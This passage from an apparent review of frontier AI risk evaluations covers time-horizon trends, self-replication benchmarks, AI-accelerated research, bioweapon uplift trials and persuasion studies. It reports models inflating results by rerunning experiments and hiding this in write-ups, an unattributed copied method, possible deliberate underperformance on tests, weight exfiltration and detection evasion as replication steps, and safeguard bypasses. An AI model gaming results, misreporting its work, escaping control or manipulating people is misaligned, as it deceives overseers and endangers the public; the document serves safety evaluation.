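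If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor as well, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The doubling time depends only on these ratios, so it doesn't change. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

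Another weak point is that METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to data from 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

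Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on groups of tasks they had not used to fit it, and it predicted success better than the standard method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction changes the history of the trend more than the estimates for current models. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that longer tasks could include another flat stretch, or a steep one, and METR's formula would not reveal it.

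Repeated runs of a model on the same task were far from independent. If they had been independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model six times on one task therefore gives much less information than testing it on six different tasks, and a model that has failed a task several times may be unable to do it at all.

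The curve relating success to task length does not by itself show why models fail. Success can decline with length because an agent has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, or because it finds some tasks easy and others impossible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a November reanalysis of METR's data, argues that the curve cannot identify how the risk changes during a task and that researchers need results from repeated runs to find out. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, likewise treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary rather than a theory of how reasoning fails.

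None of these reanalyses tests whether METR's tasks resemble real work. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks whether it passes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

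Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of a given number of hours can do office tasks that take people that long. It is a weaker objection to the trend in time horizons. The figures Naam criticises are extrapolated from a different index of ability, not measured directly by METR, and a company's staff are likely to give a model messier jobs that depend on knowledge it does not have. A constant gap between tests and real work would also leave the doubling time unchanged. However, Naam argues that the gap is growing, and if so, even the trend overstates practical progress.

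### Self-replication

Testers do not let a model loose on the internet to see whether it spreads. They split self-replication into parts and test each one in a controlled setting, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini in 2024. AISI's RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, covers four parts:

- obtaining resources, such as money and access to servers
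- copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems
- getting the copy to run on new computers
- keeping it running there for a long time

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. The best of the five models in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves and extract weights from poorly protected systems. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and other services use, and setting up copies that would survive for long. RepliBench concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

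AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 showed that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Passing each stage separately is easier than completing the whole sequence. If a model had a 70% chance of passing each of four stages, and one failure ended the attempt, it would succeed overall only 24% of the time. But a model that can retry a stage without anyone noticing has much better odds. Some models can also skip a stage. For example, an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its own weights.

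These results come from models several generations older than Astra, and newer evidence from cybersecurity bears on some of the same parts. The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggest that getting out of a developer's systems and into someone else's is a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2025. Staying there may be a larger obstacle, because Astra was much worse at evading detection than at breaking in, and a copy of a frontier model would need a lot of expensive hardware whose owner would have reason to watch it.

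### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In early 2026, Anthropic argued that automated research posed very little risk, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job.

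Counting output avoids the problems of a survey but creates others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because researchers do much more than write code, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research as a whole. In every model, a researcher's effective output more than doubled. The estimate assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from before 2025, and Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with it.

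METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public measure is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central result is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

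METR's estimate of the acceleration in AI progress depends on how it analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

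The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), working only from METR's public report, argues that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a larger speed-up for the people doing the research. If a developer's computing power and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace makes it 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses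 a range of two to three times.

Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power unchanged, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

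The figure of ten is uncertain because it depends on how much labour contributes to the result. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling the rate of improvement would take about five times the labour, not nine. The staff reports are also weak support, given METR's earlier criticism of such surveys. The more reliable conclusion is that, as long as computing power limits research, researchers must speed up by more than overall progress does.

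Cotra believes that Anthropic has already met the condition of doubled progress in its threshold for AI research. Anthropic said in the filing for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost at the required factor of 2, but its interval extends well to either side, so the public evidence cannot settle whether Anthropic has met the condition. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

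### Can a model do the research alone?

Epoch AI's October 2026 test, InnovationEval, produced a much less impressive result. It gave models a researcher's whole job, from devising a new training method to programming it, running the experiments and improving it. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access.

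*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

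Both models presented their work as better than it was. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, and their recorded reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own. Staff had to check every claim, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

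Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out a research idea is still an obstacle even for a model that already knows the idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seemed to have learned about the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging the source, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up.

METR's assessment and Epoch AI's test suggest different conclusions mainly because they measure different things. METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when skilled people choose the direction, use AI for much of the work and discard what fails. Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, measures what AI can do without those people. A model that writes code and runs experiments ten times as fast as a person could greatly accelerate a laboratory's work and still fail InnovationEval, if the laboratory's researchers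 had supplied the ideas and caught the mistakes.

The measures also differ. Anthropic's index consists of benchmarks with clear answers, the kind on which models have improved fastest, so it may overstate progress on harder problems. InnovationEval compares models with a single successful paper. Most human research projects do not produce a method that good, and a laboratory can run many attempts at once and keep the best. METR also had data on internal models that outsiders could not test.

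METR's question is more relevant to the threat of compressed progress, because AI can speed up research before any model can work alone. InnovationEval is more useful for judging how much people still contribute, and therefore how much chance they have to notice when an AI system's research goes wrong.

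## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so evaluators have to judge from test questions, written plans and safe laboratory work. Models outscore experts on the questions and greatly improve the plans that novices write, but in the only large laboratory trial, they made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work.

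### Why biology is near the top of most lists

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover biological weapons in their frameworks, as do the European Code and California's law. An infection can spread from person to person, so a small group could harm far more people than it could reach directly, and it could not recall the infection once released. Lack of expertise has helped keep the number of people able to attempt this small, and language models offer expertise. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service, raised the same concern in October.

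Some of that expertise is information. Models add to what is already public by combining and interpreting scattered material and tailoring advice to a particular purpose, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models can also write a detailed laboratory protocol, suited to the reader's level of knowledge, in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. Models can also suggest why an experiment went wrong. In mid-2025, the institute saw them beat experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs.

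A model cannot supply materials, a laboratory or hands-on skill. Much of the disagreement about the risk is over how much of a barrier these would be to someone who had good advice.

### Question sets

AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models outscored the biology experts at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts.

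The gap is wider on questions about practical problems in virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reports that the model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so clues in the wording probably do not explain the result. Both scores were roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. However, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in ability.

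These tests don't measure whether a novice could get the same help. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Laboratory work also requires deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on this by giving them the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asking them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an experienced user would get much more out of them than a beginner. The test is small, and it measures agreement with what each laboratory decided,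 which may not have been the only sensible choice.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so the tests may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work.

### Written plans

A second approach tests what novices can produce on paper or on a computer, with and without a model. AISI had non-experts write protocols for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

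This does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that 20% of people succeed unaided. Their odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, and converting back gives

1.175 / (1 + 1.175) ≈ 54%

The success rate in this example is therefore 2.7 times as high, not 4.7 times. The 20% is only an illustration, and what the result means in practice depends heavily on the starting success rate.

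| Success rate without a model | Rate at 4.7 times the odds | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% |

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of computer-based work, giving participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with model access also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

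The study was small. Ten participants without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without a model, and 47 with scientific training did the programming tasks. Some participants found a few of the questions online. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

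A good plan may still fail in the laboratory. AISI has tested selected model-written protocols and confirmed that they can work, but a protocol that a trained scientist could carry out may be useless to someone without that training.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of that step. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

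The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask. They had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included items they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

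The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the model could plausibly have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

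The study could still rule out very large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as they did for AISI's written protocols, about a quarter of the model group would have finished, but the upper end of the interval corresponds to only about 17%. The two studies differed in their tasks and possibly in their models, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit seen in written protocols did not extend to laboratory work.

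The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, a larger share of the model group than the internet group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis because the main one had so little statistical power, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been.

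Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the model users' confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth. Two-fifths of the model users never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, it gives no figures for those studies, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder at the tasks.

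### Was it the hands or the advice?

A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes it less likely that the novices in the trial had good advice but lacked the skill to follow it. It reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before joining them.

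The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them made the correct products, which seemed to be due to poor manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

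That figure may overstate the participants' ability, since those who made the right choices were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. Even so, choosing the pieces was an information problem, which models ought to be good at, and mid-2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. As of early November 2026, they still described such trials as yet to come, and nobody seems to have published one of similar size with newer models.

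### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Developers used to be able to cite low scores as evidence that a model knew less than a virologist and so was unlikely to replace one. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that this argument failed once models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. High scores do not show that a model would help a novice in practice, but developers have lost their easiest argument that it would not.

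In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding precautions, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could provide meaningful help. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, and in September 2026 it again cited precaution for GPT-6 Astra.

The next card shows how hard these classifications are to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has one group of biological tests for the High threshold and another for Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that both new models "meet" the High threshold, which is firmer than saying that OpenAI could not rule it out. But Mowshowitz also notes that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly. OpenAI may have become surer of its earlier judgement, but the lower scores do not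 explain why.

For more advanced threats, the evidence was largely expert opinion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known ideas into new threats. They were imitating a person with little specialised knowledge at an early stage of planning, so the exercise does not show what a determined team of experts could get from the model. In another test, the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

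Mowshowitz doubted that the models belonged at the Critical level in biology, but he was not confident, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on such tests.

A company that classifies a model as dangerous as a precaution accepts that, if it is wrong, its filters will turn away some legitimate scientists, because wrongly treating the model as safe could help cause deaths. It can reasonably add safeguards when it sees a one-in-ten chance of danger, even though the model is probably not dangerous. Readers who take the classification as a finding of danger will therefore overestimate what the company knows. Outsiders can also learn little about progress from the label, because OpenAI has applied it to models of very different ability since 2025.

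In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in less than a month, after having the model attack real software. Biology has no comparably quick check. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop, and they improve with use. The argument assumes that the company can tighten its safeguards later, which it cannot do for a model whose weights it has already published.

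Precaution helps only to the extent that the safeguards it triggers work. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. AISI got past the biological safeguards in two tests on models released six months apart, but the time an expert needed to do so rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

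### Do physical barriers keep the risk low?

A fair number of scientists think existing measures are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The case for this view is that an attacker's main obstacles are materials, equipment and skill rather than advice. The trial removed much of that difficulty by providing a stocked laboratory, separating the tasks and simplifying some of them, yet roughly 19 in 20 participants using a model still failed to complete the core work. A real attempt should be harder, because the attacker would have to work in secret and without a supplier.

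In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reject the part of this argument that concerns skill. Drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their SecureBio colleagues, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic techniques. The trial gives their argument some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group learned to do it, and five people in that group completed all three core tasks without AI. Inexperience did slow most of the novices, but the possible harm is so large that a model could matter even if it helped only a few more of them succeed.

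The argument about materials is stronger, because no published uplift trial has tested it. But a model may also make materials easier to obtain. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading the software that screens DNA orders. This means that advice and materials are not entirely separate problems, although fooling screening software in a test falls far short of receiving an order.

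Trials can also test the wrong people. METR notes that Active Site's trial included only novices, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Some of the worrying use so far has come from trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research.

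Better evidence will be slow to arrive. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Some of the evidence may also never be public. According to ASIS International, the International AI Safety Report warns that researchers could inadvertently break national security laws or international treaties by studying how AI helps with weapons or by publishing their results.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. But models have improved a lot since then, and the trial provided little information about people with training, so it is poor evidence that the risk is low now. Neither side has directly measured how much a 2026 model helps in a laboratory. For now, the case for strong safeguards rests more on the size of the possible harm than on proof of uplift.

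### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemical weapons are not contagious, so the harm depends much more on how much an attacker can make and deliver. Materials and equipment therefore matter more, and advice matters less. AI can still help with design. MIT Technology Review describes a drug-discovery system that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when researchers reversed its purpose. However, a list of molecules does not include instructions for making them, and that system was a specialised tool rather than a chatbot. On AISI's chemistry questions, language models were slower to overtake experts than in biology but were catching up quickly in 2025. Developers seem to test chemistry less. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Six are plainly about biology, and the other two concern laboratory procedures and troubleshooting.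 A model's classification in the combined category may therefore reveal little about chemical weapons in particular.

Outsiders have even less evidence about how much models could help with nuclear weapons. None of the question sets, written-plan studies or laboratory trials described above covers them, and a government that helps a company test its models has good reason to keep the questions and results secret. The need for fissile material limits how much a model could help a small group, but it is less of a limit for a state programme that already has the material and lacks particular expertise.

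## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is easier to test on people than most dangerous capabilities, because researchers can safely let a chatbot try to change thousands of people's minds about a political issue, but they cannot let volunteers build a weapon. It is much harder to say how persuasive a model must be before it is dangerous.

### What to measure

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, misrepresenting the facts or inventing a deadline. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

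Researchers at Google DeepMind separate two kinds of harm from manipulation. It interferes with how people make decisions, which is a harm even if they choose well. It can also lead to a bad outcome, such as a ruinous investment. Honest arguments can lead to bad outcomes too, so a study that records only outcomes cannot show that anyone was manipulated. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Testers cannot ethically inflict such harm on volunteers, so they must use milder substitutes.

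Testers must also choose between measuring opinions, which is easy, and measuring actions, which often matter more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, with 14,779 British adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

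The persuasion strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a stronger link, but the individual results also suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased most among those who already did. A test that measures only opinions would therefore miss a model's ability to get sympathisers to act, which may be all that a campaigner or an extremist recruiter needs.

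### Three test designs

In the most common design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model, and rate it again. A control group has a conversation about something else. The main weakness is that researchers pay participants for their attention, and few people would otherwise choose to spend ten minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

In the second design, the model tries to get the participant to do something, such as sign a petition or give money. The 2024 tests of Gemini 1.0 by Phuong and colleagues included early examples. Such tests are closer to the real concern, but ethical limits and budgets keep the stakes low, and someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus might not give away their savings.

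The third design replaces the person with another model, which makes it easy enough to repeat for every release. In a word game called MakeMeSay, a model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret codeword, without using the word or letting the other model guess it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI inferred that the model's persuasive abilities did not pose significant risks.

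That inference isn't reasonable, because the game is a different task from persuading a person, not an easier version of it. The game rewards steering a conversation without being noticed, and a model could be bad at that but good at arguing for a policy.

Scores against simulated targets also depend on the target. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well models could change other models' opinions. Recent reasoning models did much better than earlier ones, but training the target models to resist persuasion reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%. The persuader may also behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

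### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. Many small shifts can produce such an average, so the GPT-4o result does not mean that 12% of people changed sides.

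Talking with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
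| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The small gain from tailoring is surprising because much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages aimed at individuals. The gain from picking the best reply may matter more for safety. It raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a model that no company could switch off and that is about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

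More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts and evidence. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

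False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A Llama model instructed to make up information made more errors but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most claims, and some of those claims were wrong, so a model can mislead many people even if its operator asks it only for facts and evidence.

### Models against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a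 model.

The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. One of the models was Grok 4.20, but the headline results pool several models, so they do not show how well it did by itself.

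The advantage came mainly from speed and volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The rules may have widened the gap, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

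A final experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any amount of it. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7p.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

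Nobody seems to have published a human persuasion study of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Results from older models may be a better guide to newer ones in persuasion than in cybersecurity, because scaling up models made them only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. But the two versions of GPT-4o show that a change in training can make a new release noticeably more persuasive even when the model is no larger.

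### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind is unusual in using a human study to decide whether a model has reached a manipulation threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the cards on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly in the statistical tests. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to its alert threshold.

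Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If 20% of the people reading cards changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean about 47% of those talking to the model did.

Akbulut and colleagues then published a much larger set of studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards instead.

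In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics, the easiest test to run, is therefore a poor way to predict how much influence a model will have, although the tactics may be objectionable in themselves.

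The results also varied by topic and country. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A threshold based on one topic in one country could miss a problem with other topics or in other countries.

The studies had no group that talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal, so they cannot separate the effect of a model pushing a position from the effect of having a conversation instead of reading cards. People may have invested more confidently partly because they could ask questions.

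### Why a threshold is hard to set

To meet Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, a model must be persuasive enough to lead to severe harm. An odds ratio from a short online study cannot show that a model is this persuasive, because the harm would depend on how many people the model reached, how often it reached them, and what else they heard.

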